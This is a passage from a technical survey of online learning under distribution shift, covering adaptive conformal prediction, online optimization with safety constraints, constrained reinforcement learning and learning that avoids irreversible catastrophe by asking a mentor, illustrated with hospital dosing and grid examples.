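Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If a new infection makes stays less predictable, new errors tend to rank near the top, and a margin of 3 days is too narrow. The size of the drop in coverage is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares eight supply-chain tasks that went through the same shift, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Drops in coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but their results hardly correlated with the loss of coverage.

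### Widening after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed margin with one that responds to misses. Let $\alpha$ be the promised miss rate, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set in round $t$ misses and 0 otherwise. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps a working level $\alpha_t$ and uses the margin that would have covered a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors. Once the truth is known, it updates the level:

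$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a target error rate of 0.1 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next set. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, which narrows the next set, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Because the updates add up to $\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1$, the errors can't drift far from the target:

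$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If the level starts at 0.1, this bound is 0.181 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0181 after 10,000. These figures come from the case in which the sets are wider than necessary and miss too rarely. The same argument gives a much tighter limit in the harmful direction. Extra misses push the level down, and it can fall by at most 0.105 in total, so there can never be more than 21 misses above the target. Over 1,000 rounds, that means at most 121 misses instead of the promised 100, whereas the 0.181 bound alone would allow 281.

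A larger step tightens both limits but makes the sets unstable. With a step of 0.05, three misses in a row would lower the level from 0.1 to below 0, and the next set would contain every possible answer.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and report that it performed well on all of them. A method with a fixed level failed to keep its coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. However, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. A 10% error rate allows 50 misses in such a window, and all 50 could fall within ten weeks.

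### What a correct average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes ACI's guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because coverage is right only on average over the whole stream. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a week. If every prediction set contains the truth for nine weeks and every set misses in the tenth, the miss rate over the ten weeks is exactly the promised 10%.

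ACI permits this outcome, and the good weeks make it easier. The 900 hits raise the level from 0.1 to 0.55, so by the tenth week the margin is only wide enough to cover 45% of past errors. The 100 misses then bring the level back to 0.1. After 1,800 hits in a row, the level would reach 1, and more than 220 consecutive misses could follow.

A learner can also keep the promised error rate without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that gives the set of all answers in 90% of rounds and the empty set in the other 10%. Its sets contain the correct answer 90% of the time, but none of them is useful.

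Regret exposes this trick. ACI is a form of online gradient descent on the quantile loss, which for a target of 0.1 charges a margin $s$, when the patient needed a margin $S$,

$$\max\{0.9\,(S-s),\; 0.1\,(s-S)\}.$$

Suppose every prediction is wrong by exactly 3 days, and no error can exceed 30 days. A margin of 30 days covers every patient and a margin of 0 covers none, but both have a loss of 2.7 per patient. A fixed margin of 3 days has no loss, so a learner that switches between 30 and 0 has a regret of 2,700 over 1,000 patients.

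### Guarantees over shorter periods

An average over the whole horizon can hide a bad week, so later methods limit regret over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) introduces DtACI ("dynamically-tuned ACI"), which runs eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and weights them by their losses, much as Ader does. Unlike Ader, DtACI also returns a little weight to every copy in each round, so a copy with large steps can take over quickly when a calm period ends.

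The comparator is the level $\alpha_t^*$ that would give exactly the promised coverage in each round. On any window $I$ of a length chosen in advance, the average dynamic regret of DtACI is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log |I|}{|I|}} + \sqrt{\frac{P_I}{|I|}},$$

where $P_I$ is the path length of the best levels within the window. Gibbs and Candès use windows of 500 rounds in their experiments. With its constants, the bound for 500 rounds is above 0.2 per round even if the best level never moves. A learner that always gave the set of all answers would have a regret of at most 0.1 per round, so at this length the theorem doesn't rule out useless sets.

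In tests, the method did much better than the bound requires. When Gibbs and Candès forecast COVID-19 cases a week ahead, DtACI kept coverage close to 90% in the four large urban counties they show, through several waves of infection. A fixed level produced large swings in some of these counties and a lasting error in others.

In return, DtACI gives up ACI's guarantee that the long-run average miss rate will equal the target. The rate can settle slightly away from it, although Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in their examples. Shrinking two of the settings over time removes the difference, but old data then counts for more and the method reacts more slowly.

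Bhatnagar and colleagues go further and bound the interval regret for all lengths at once. Their algorithm, SAOCP (for "strongly adaptive online conformal prediction"), starts a new copy of gradient descent in every round and gives each copy a limited lifetime. If no margin can exceed $D$, its regret on any interval of $k$ rounds is at most

$$15D\sqrt{k(\log T + 1)}.$$

The constants also matter here, because always using the largest margin gives a regret of at most $0.1Dk$, which is below this bound on every interval shorter than about 300,000 rounds.

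Low regret on an interval also doesn't ensure the right coverage there. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove approximately correct coverage on every interval, but only under assumptions about how the data vary. Even then, the coverage error on an interval of $k$ rounds is at best of order $k^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.47 for 20 rounds and 0.1 for 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In their experiments, however, SAOCP reduced the clustering of misses considerably. The table shows results for 4,227 daily time series from fields such as industry, finance and transport, with a target coverage of 90%. The forecasts came from Prophet, a widely used model, and each test covered 120 steps. FACI is an earlier version of DtACI. The last column gives the largest gap between actual and promised coverage over any 20 consecutive steps, averaged over the series.

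| Method | Coverage | Median width | Worst 20-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of all past errors | 59.9% | 0.349 | 0.614 |
| FACI | 76.7% | 0.344 | 0.397 |
| FACI, adjusting the margin directly | 86.6% | 0.352 | 0.210 |
| SAOCP | 86.7% | 0.349 | 0.172 |

In the worst 20 steps, the first method missed about 14 times and SAOCP about five times, compared with the promised two. Some clustering is unavoidable, since even independent misses at a rate of 10% would usually produce at least four misses in some stretch of 20 steps. The median widths hardly differ, which suggests that SAOCP widened its sets at the right times rather than throughout. With more accurate forecasts from another model, the first method already covered 89.6% of outcomes, and SAOCP reduced the worst 20-step error only from 0.290 to 0.238.

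### Why low regret and the right error rate are separate

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, explain why a proof of one property doesn't supply the other. A learner is in gradient equilibrium if the average gradient at its decisions goes to zero:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t) \to 0.$$

For the quantile loss, the gradient with respect to the margin is $\alpha - \text{err}_t$, so an average gradient of zero means a miss rate of exactly $\alpha$. Coverage therefore depends on the gradients of the losses rather than on the loss values used to compute regret.

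The procedure that switches between margins of 30 and 0 days has the right slopes on average but large losses, and the opposite can also happen. If every patient needs a margin of 3 days and the learner always uses 2.999, its loss is only 0.0009 per patient, but every set misses. If the margin instead approaches 3 quickly enough while staying below it, even the total regret is small, whether static or dynamic, and the miss rate is still 100%.

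Regret is the better guide in this example because a miss of 0.001 days in predicting a hospital stay is less than two minutes and does no harm. Even a narrow miss might matter for a safety limit that a patient's dose must not exceed, so the miss rate would be more informative there.

Gradient descent with a constant step reaches equilibrium under weak conditions. Adding up its updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t) = \frac{x_1 - x_{T+1}}{\eta T},$$

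which goes to zero as long as the decisions stay bounded. This is the argument behind ACI's guarantee, and it doesn't require convex losses. With squared loss, the same property means that predictions are right on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it to correct predicted lengths of stay in stored intensive-care records from Boston.

Gradient descent with steps that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ has sublinear static regret, and its miss rate also approaches the target. But this regret is measured against a fixed margin, and the later steps are small, so the learner reacts slowly to a new shift.

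*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that ordinary low regret does imply correct coverage when the data are independent and their distribution never changes. When an adversary chooses the data, the paper instead relates coverage to swap regret, which compares the learner with versions of itself that replace every use of one margin with another. Low swap regret is closely related to correct coverage among the rounds that use each margin. Requiring correct coverage for each margin rules out the trick with full and empty sets, because full sets never miss and empty sets always miss, so neither matches the promised error rate.

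Changing the loss can also connect low regret to coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers learners with only partial feedback and designs a loss that penalizes both misses and large sets. Any learner with sublinear regret on this loss achieves long-run coverage of at least the promised level.

### Conformal sets in medicine

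Fixed prediction sets can fail badly under distribution shift. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease on stored records from a different population. Coverage was only 22% to 25%, against a target of 90%. One model gave only one answer per patient, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. The study recommends monitoring coverage to detect distribution shift. It did not test ACI or use the sets to treat patients.

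ACI could restore the promised error rate in such a case without making the model's answers more trustworthy. Suppose a doctor who acts on the model's single answers is still wrong 76% of the time. If the learner answers "disease or no disease" for 87% of patients and gives a single answer for the other 13%, about 10% of all sets leave out the correct answer, which meets the promised rate.

ACI also needs the true answer after every round, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed answers as an open problem. In a clinic, the sets themselves can determine which patients get checked. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) studies systems that use conformal sets this way. Their most important failure is releasing a patient who has the condition but was never checked. Overall coverage can hide this failure completely. If 2% of patients have the condition,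 a system that answers "no disease" for everyone has 98% coverage.

The audit therefore checks whether a clinic has enough confirmed cases to justify releasing patients after a shift. A pilot with 1,000 patients and a 2% case rate would have only about 20 cases. Even if the system caught all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of cases, at 95% confidence.

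## Safety limits that must hold while the learner adapts

Some decisions must respect a limit as well as keep the loss low. A doctor wants a dose that controls a disease without exceeding what the patient tolerates, and a grid operator has to meet demand while keeping the voltage in range. Researchers model such limits by adding a constraint function $g_t$ to the usual protocol. The learner chooses $x_t$, then sees the loss $f_t$ and the constraint $g_t$, both of which may change every round. The decision was safe if $g_t(x_t) \le 0$. If a patient tolerates up to 8 mg, $g_t(x) = x - 8$, and a dose of 10 mg exceeds the limit by 2 mg.

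Regret alone is a poor measure here because breaking the limit can lower the loss. Suppose the disease responds best to 10 mg and the loss is $(x-10)^2/2$. The best safe dose, 8 mg, has a loss of 2. A learner that always gives 10 mg has zero loss, so its regret is −2 per round even though every dose is too high. Researchers therefore bound regret and violation of the limit together.

### Two ways to add up violations

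Long-term violation adds up the constraint values as they are, while hard violation counts only the breaches:

$$\text{long-term violation} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t), \qquad \text{hard violation} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{0,\, g_t(x_t)\}.$$

Suppose a learner runs for 1,000 rounds. In half of them it is unsafe, exceeding the limit by one unit, and in the other half it is one unit under the limit. Its long-term violation is 0 because the two halves cancel out, but its hard violation, which counts only the unsafe rounds, is 500.

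Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, defend the long-term measure for supply chains and energy systems, where the goal is to balance supply and demand over time. The measure makes less sense for accidents because, as Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, avoiding a collision does not undo an earlier one.

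Hard violation, which many papers call cumulative constraint violation, is still a total. Like regret, it doesn't show when breaches occur or how large each one is, so only a bound of zero guarantees that the constraints hold in every round.

### Putting a price on violation

Most methods for this problem are primal-dual, which means that they adjust a price $\lambda_t \ge 0$ on violation along with the decision itself. In a simple version, the learner repeats three steps:

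1. It chooses the decision that minimises $f_{t-1}(x) + \lambda_t\, g_{t-1}(x)$, the latest known loss plus the price times the latest known constraint.
2. It observes $f_t$ and $g_t$.
3. It updates the price to $\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_t + \gamma\, g_t(x_t)\}$, so the price rises after a breach and falls after a round with room to spare.

In the dosing example, the learner minimises $(x-10)^2/2 + \lambda(x-8)$ and therefore gives $10 - \lambda$ mg, which meets the 8 mg limit when $\lambda = 2$. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\gamma = 1/2$, the doses are 10, 9, 8.5, 8.25 mg and so on, and the excess adds up to 4 mg. Because the learner finds the limit only by exceeding it, a later fall in the patient's tolerance to 6 mg leads to doses of 8, 7, 6.5 mg and so on, which add another 4 mg of excess.

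Each update raises the price by at least $\gamma g_t(x_t)$. If the price starts at 0, it follows that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t) \le \frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\gamma},$$

so a proof that the price stays low also limits the long-term violation. It doesn't limit the hard violation in the same way. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the doses swing around the limit: 10, 7, 8.5, 7.75 and so on. The long-term violation approaches 1.3 mg, but the hard violation is twice that.

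### A comparator that is safe only on average

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, compare a learner with the best fixed decision, or fixed random mix of decisions, that satisfies the limit on average over the whole sequence. They prove that, in general, no learner can match this comparator's average reward while also satisfying the limit on average.

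Their proof uses a game with two actions and two kinds of round:

| Action | Calm round | Dangerous round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, one unit under the limit | reward 1, one unit over the limit |
| Cautious | reward 0, one unit under the limit | reward −1, one unit under the limit |

The adversary starts with dangerous rounds and continues until the learner's share of bold actions is at most three-quarters. If that never happens, the learner breaks the limit on average. Otherwise the adversary switches to calm rounds until there have been as many calm rounds as dangerous ones. In hindsight, always choosing the bold action would then have met the limit on average and earned 1 per round.

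For example, a learner might choose the bold action in 375 of 500 dangerous rounds and in all 500 calm rounds that follow. It earns $375 - 125 + 500 = 750$, and the comparator earns 1,000. The adversary then repeats the cycle. At the end of each cycle, any learner has chosen the bold action in at most seven-eighths of all rounds, so its regret is at least $T/8$. During the dangerous rounds, the learner can't know whether calm ones will follow. When half the rounds are dangerous, the most it can guarantee in the long run is an average reward of 1/2.

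This comparator is one unit over the limit in half the rounds and one unit under it in the rest, which few people would call safe. Sarkar and Sinha (2025) write in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* that later researchers avoided the impossibility result by requiring the comparator to be safe in every round. In the game, a fixed comparator would then have to be cautious throughout and would earn −500, which is easy to beat.

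Some papers compromise between these requirements. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the comparator to stay within its budget over every window of $K$ rounds. If $K$ is 100, this rules out 500 dangerous rounds of bold choices. Stradi and colleagues keep a comparator that is safe on average, but their bounds grow with how much the environment changes. In the game, that change is proportional to $T$, so their result is consistent with the impossibility.

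### Current bounds

In *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) review earlier bounds by Cao and Liu, Yi and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues, and prove a new one. The table gives the rates, without constants, for 10,000 rounds and a path length of 10. In the last row, the variation of the losses, $V_f$, and the variation of the constraints, $V_g$, add up to 10.

| Result | Limits | Violation counted | Dynamic regret | Violation |
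|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Liu, 2019 | changing | long-term | $\sqrt{P_T T}$: 316 | $T^{3/4}P_T^{1/4}$: 1,778 |
| Yi and colleagues, 2021 | fixed | hard | $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$: 332 | $\sqrt{T}$: 100 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | changing | hard | $P_T\sqrt{T}$: 1,000 | $\sqrt{T\log T}$: 303 |
| Hamoud and colleagues, 2025 | changing slowly | hard | $\sqrt{(V_f+V_g)T}$: 316 | 0 |

The bounds by Guo and colleagues and by Hamoud and colleagues require strongly convex losses.

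Sarkar and Sinha assume only that the losses and constraints are convex, and let an adversary choose both. Their algorithm runs gradient descent on the loss plus a weighted penalty for constraint violations. The weight is $a_t e^{a_t Q_t}$, where $Q_t$ is at least the total hard violation so far and $a_t$ shrinks slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$. Safe rounds are never subtracted from $Q_t$, so they can't offset earlier violations.

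After any number of rounds $t$, the static regret is of order $\sqrt{t}$, and so is the hard violation, up to logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know the horizon. A second version bounds dynamic regret and adapts to the path length without knowing it in advance.

The logarithmic factors are large, however. Sarkar and Sinha scale the problem so that the violation in any one round is at most 1/2. After a million rounds, their bound on total violation is about 865,000, but a learner that broke the limit as badly as possible in every round would reach only 500,000. The bound drops below the worst possible total only after about four million rounds.

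Violation bounds can be much lower if the limit moves slowly. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a violation bound of order $\sqrt{T\delta} + T\delta$ for constraints that vary smoothly at a rate $\delta$ per round. For 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.001$, this is about 13, compared with 100 for the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. The method caps the step size of the penalty weight so that a small shift in the limit can't make the weight overshoot. The regret bound gains a term of order $T\delta$, which is 10 here. But if the limit keeps drifting at a steady rate, both $T\delta$ terms grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

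### Starting from a decision known to be safe

A learner that must never breach an unknown limit can't find the limit by exceeding it, so it needs at least one decision known to be safe from the start. It can then use measurements near that decision to work out what else is safe. *Dynamic Regret Analysis of Safe Distributed Online Optimization* (Chang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) analyses this approach for a network of learners, such as the controllers of an electricity grid, in which each learner sees only part of the loss and shares information with its neighbours.

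The constraints are linear, with unknown coefficients. Every controller knows a safe baseline decision $x^s$ and the gap $\Delta$ between the baseline and the limit. It begins by trying random variations,

$$x_t = (1-\gamma)\,x^s + \gamma\,\zeta_t, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\Delta}{L\,L_A},$$

where $\zeta_t$ is a random decision of size at most $L$, and $L_A$ limits how strongly one unit of the decision can affect the constraint.

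Suppose the baseline is to inject no power, and the voltage may rise by at most 10 volts. Each unit of power raises the voltage by 2 volts, but the controller is given only an upper bound of 4 volts per unit. If $L$ is 10 units, then $\gamma = 10/40 = 1/4$, so the controller tries injections of up to 2.5 units, which would be safe even at 4 volts per unit.

The controller then estimates the effect from noisy voltage measurements. If its estimate is 2 volts per unit, with an error of at most 0.2, it has to allow for 2.2 and can safely inject up to 4.5 units. Four times as many measurements would halve the error and raise this limit to about 4.8 units, closer to the true maximum of 5.

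After this exploration phase, each controller runs gradient descent within its own estimated safe set and averages its decision with its neighbours' decisions. The average is also safe, because the true safe set is convex.

This safety increases the regret in two ways. Exploration takes on the order of $T^{2/3}$ rounds, during which the controllers ignore the losses. The remaining error is then of order $T^{-1/3}$, and the margin it requires adds regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over the rest of the horizon. For convex losses, the full bound on dynamic regret is of order

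$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log T} + T^{1/3}P_T,$$

compared with $\sqrt{T}(1+P_T)$ if the limits are known. For a million rounds and a path length of 10, these rates are about 38,000 and 11,000. The difference understates the price of not knowing the limits, because the second rate uses the common step size of $1/\sqrt{T}$. For a single learner with known limits, Ader's rate would be about 3,300.

Regret may be lower if the learner keeps refining its estimate while it optimises. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for unknown linear constraints, measured against the best fixed safe action. Its method combines optimism about which actions are worth exploring with pessimism about which are safe.

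Both safety guarantees hold only with high probability. For Chang and colleagues' method, a failure could affect many rounds, because the controllers estimate the safe set once and keep using it. If a bad estimate makes an unsafe decision look safe, the same breach can happen repeatedly.

The method also assumes that the constraints never change, although the losses may. If each unit's effect rose from 2 to 2.5 volts, a controller that kept injecting 4.5 units would raise the voltage by about 11.3 volts and exceed the limit every time.

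### When the safe region drifts

Hamoud and colleagues allow the limit itself to move, provided that the constraint function changes by at most a known amount $\delta$ from one round to the next. The learner then needs only a margin of $\delta$. If it chooses a decision with $g_{t-1}(x_t) \le -\delta$, then

$$g_t(x_t) \le g_{t-1}(x_t) + \delta \le 0.$$

If a patient tolerated 8 mg yesterday and their tolerance can change by at most 0.1 mg a day, 7.9 mg is safe today.

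Their simplest algorithm chooses the decision that would have been best in the previous round, subject to this margin. A more efficient version adjusts a penalty weight on the constraint instead of solving the full constrained problem each round. It raises the weight by a large step when the last decision came too close to the limit, and lowers it by a small step when there was room to spare.

Suppose the dose is 7.9 mg, the penalty weight is 2.1, and the tolerance has just fallen from 8 to 7.9 mg. The dose was still safe, but it is 0.1 mg above the limit that includes the safety margin. With a step size of 2, the penalty weight rises to 2.3 and the next dose is 7.7 mg, which is safe even if the tolerance falls again to 7.8 mg. With a step size of 1/2, the next dose would be 7.85 mg, which could exceed that new tolerance. If the tolerance stays at 7.9 mg after the dose drops to 7.7 mg, a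 step size of 1 then raises the dose to 7.8 mg.

For strongly convex losses, both versions have no violations in any round and dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{(V_f+V_g)T}$. Without strong convexity, the regret is much higher. The table shows the rates for a million rounds and a total variation of 10, again without constants.

| Losses | Exact solution every round | Price updates |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 3,200 | 3,200 |
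| Convex | 21,500 | 193,000 |

As with the drifting bandit, the per-round bound doesn't fall when drift is steady. If the losses are fixed and strongly convex and the drift is at most $\delta$ per round, $V_g$ is at most $\delta T$ and the rate is $\sqrt{\delta}$ per round, or 0.01 for $\delta = 0.0001$.

The guarantee requires a safe first decision, enough room within the limit in every round, and a correct value of $\delta$. If a patient's kidneys fail overnight and the tolerance drops from 8 to 4 mg, a dose of 7.9 mg is almost twice the safe amount. Setting $\delta$ to 4 from the start would prevent this, but the patient could never receive more than 4 mg, even while tolerating 8. Hamoud and colleagues note that an abrupt change can make safety impossible to guarantee.

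The learner must also see the whole constraint function after every round. A hospital would have to learn exactly how much each patient could tolerate, not just whether the dose they received caused side effects. Chang and colleagues allow noisy measurements but require a fixed limit, and Hamoud and colleagues require exact observations when the limit moves, so neither guarantee covers a limit that drifts and has to be estimated from noisy data.

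Hamoud and colleagues report that Hutchinson and Alizadeh also achieve zero violation if the safe region can only grow, so a safe decision stays safe. Kolev and colleagues instead allow small breaches. If the limit moves by at most order $1/t$ in round $t$, the breach in that round is at most of order $1/\sqrt{t}$, or about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

### Reinforcement learning with limits

In constrained reinforcement learning, the limit applies to the expected total of some safety measure over an episode, such as one patient's course of treatment. Ding and Lavaei study the case where the rewards, the safety measure and the chances of moving between states can all drift. Their algorithm penalizes violations of the limit and restarts periodically, and it requires the variation budgets in advance.

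It also needs more information about the constraints. One option is to know how much the constraints and transitions vary between each pair of restarts. The designer can then trade regret against long-term violation. Counting only the dependence on $M$, the number of episodes, the rates at one end of this trade-off are $M^{2/3}$ for regret and $M^{5/6}$ for violation, or 10,000 and 100,000 for a million episodes. At the other end, both rates are $M^{3/4}$, or about 32,000.

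The other option is to know that some policy always satisfies the limit with at least $\kappa$ to spare. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and a total variation of $B$, including changes in the best policy, regret and long-term violation are then both of order

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/3}H^{5/2}M^{2/3}B^{1/3}.$$

For 100 states, five actions, ten steps, a million episodes, $B = 10$ and $\kappa = 1$, the rate is about 250 million. The largest possible regret over those episodes is only 10 million, and the rate stays above the maximum until about 16 billion episodes.

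Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, claim zero constraint violation. Their algorithm aims for a slightly stricter limit than the real one, restarts on a schedule and updates the penalty weight on constraint violations once per restart. Its dynamic regret over $K$ episodes grows as $B^{1/3}K^{4/5}$ if the variation budget $B$, a limit on the environment's total change, is known, and as $B^{1/3}K^{8/9}$ if it isn't.

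"Zero", however, refers to the long-term violation, so a learner that was one unit over the limit in 500 episodes and one unit under it in the other 500 would qualify. The theorem for a known budget also requires

$$K \ge \left(\frac{16\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{\kappa}\right)^5, \qquad \iota = 128\ln\bigl(\sqrt{2SAH}\,K\bigr).$$

For the same numbers of states, actions and steps, and $\kappa = 1$, that means more than $10^{59}$ episodes. The algorithm may work much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

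Stradi and colleagues bound hard violation instead, so safe episodes can't cancel unsafe ones. Over $T$ episodes, their bounds on regret and violation are both of order $\sqrt{T} + C$, up to logarithmic and other factors, where $C$ is the episodes' total departure from one fixed environment. If 50 of 10,000 episodes each depart by 1, $\sqrt{T} + C$ is 150. If the environment changes permanently halfway through, $C$ is proportional to $T$ and the bound allows violations throughout. Their regret is static, so it doesn't show whether the learner follows the change.

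Even zero hard violation would not protect each patient, because all three papers apply the limit to an expected value. Suppose each episode is one patient and the expected toxicity may be at most 1. A policy that gives every patient a 10% chance of toxicity 10, and otherwise causes none, satisfies this limit in every episode, but about one patient in ten suffers ten times the permitted average.

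## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Nothing can make up for a patient's death, whereas a breach of a safety limit can be small, and in a supply chain a later surplus can even make up for it. When a mistake can't be undone, the learner should be judged by the chance that it never makes one. A low average loss doesn't ensure that this chance is high.

Suppose each of $T = 10{,}000$ rounds carries a 1% chance of disaster. If the loss in each round is that chance, the regret against a perfectly safe comparator is 100, or $\sqrt{T}$, which much of the theory counts as a success. But the chance of surviving every round is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. If regret keeps growing as $\sqrt{T}$, a longer horizon lowers the average regret per round but makes survival even less likely.

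| Rounds | Risk per round | Sum of the risks | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $3 \times 10^{-435}$ |

If $c_t$ is the chance of disaster in round $t$, given that none has happened before, then

$$1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-c_t) \;\le\; e^{-\sum_t c_t}.$$

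Survival is therefore likely only if the sum of the risks is small. A 99% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds requires an average risk of about one in a million per round. Regret measured this way must be subconstant, meaning that the total goes to zero as the horizon grows.

### Multiplying the chances

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make the chance of survival the objective. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In each round the learner sees a description $x_t$ of the current case. It then either chooses an action $y_t$ itself or asks a mentor, such as a supervising doctor, who chooses for it. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is then the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether,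 even if the rounds are not independent. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in case $x$, regret is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The learner never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Payoffs are hidden because doctors can see whether a patient died, but not how likely the death was.

This regret compares the learner with its mentor, so low regret is reassuring only to the extent that the mentor is safe. A mentor with a one in 10,000 risk of an irreversible mistake per round has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one, and a learner with zero regret would do no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it is perhaps better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

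A learner needs some outside help to avoid mistakes that cannot be undone. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one of which leads to lasting good and the other to lasting harm. It has no data to tell them apart, and trying one to find out may itself cause the lasting harm.

### Learning from similar cases

The mentor can't answer every question, so the learner has to apply old answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: for some number $L$, and for any two cases $x$ and $x'$,

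$$\lvert \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x')) \rvert \le L \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Doing what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. If $L$ is half a percentage point per millimetre, treating a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray as the mentor treated a 3 mm spot adds at most 0.05 percentage points of risk.

Under this assumption, if the mentor operates on spots above 3 mm and leaves smaller ones alone, both choices must be almost equally safe for spots close to 3 mm. If the danger does jump at 3 mm, the description of the cases has to place spots of 2.9 and 3.1 mm far apart. The learner doesn't need to know $L$ or the right description, but it must be able to measure how far a new case is from the nearest relevant old one.

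### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with local generalization, a learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than $T$. This example, with $L = 1$, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, shows how the proof works.

Each case is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the edges, but its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The learner can't infer anything about one section from an answer about another, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, so the learner's chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

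The learner could ask about every section if there were only 1,000, while with a million sections each wrong action would carry so little risk that the risks would add up to at most 1/2. An adversary therefore uses more sections than there are questions but fewer than there are rounds. The worst-case regret then approaches its maximum of 1 as the horizon grows, even if the learner knows $L$ and all the cases in advance.

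### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The construction needs mentor policies that become more complicated as the horizon grows. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the learner knows a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. They offer two versions of the condition:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner, if the learner sees the correct action after every guess and some policy in the class is always right. The cases can then come in any order.
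- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. The adversary must then draw cases from distributions that aren't too concentrated in any small region.

Rules of the form "operate if the lump is larger than $c$" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule operates on the smaller of two lumps and leaves the larger. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite if $c$ can be any number in a range, because an adversary can keep presenting a lump whose size is in the middle of the range that remains. If $c$ has only 16 possible values, their Littlestone dimension is 4.

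The algorithm combines a predictor of the mentor's action with a test of familiarity. In the version given in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), where $n$ numbers describe each case, the learner asks the mentor unless a stored case within a distance of $T^{-1/(n+1)}$ has the same action as the predictor now proposes.

For example, suppose lumps measure up to 100 mm, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the horizon is 10,000 rounds. The distance is then 0.01, or 1 mm. The learner has stored two answers, which are to wait at 30 mm and to operate at 42 mm.

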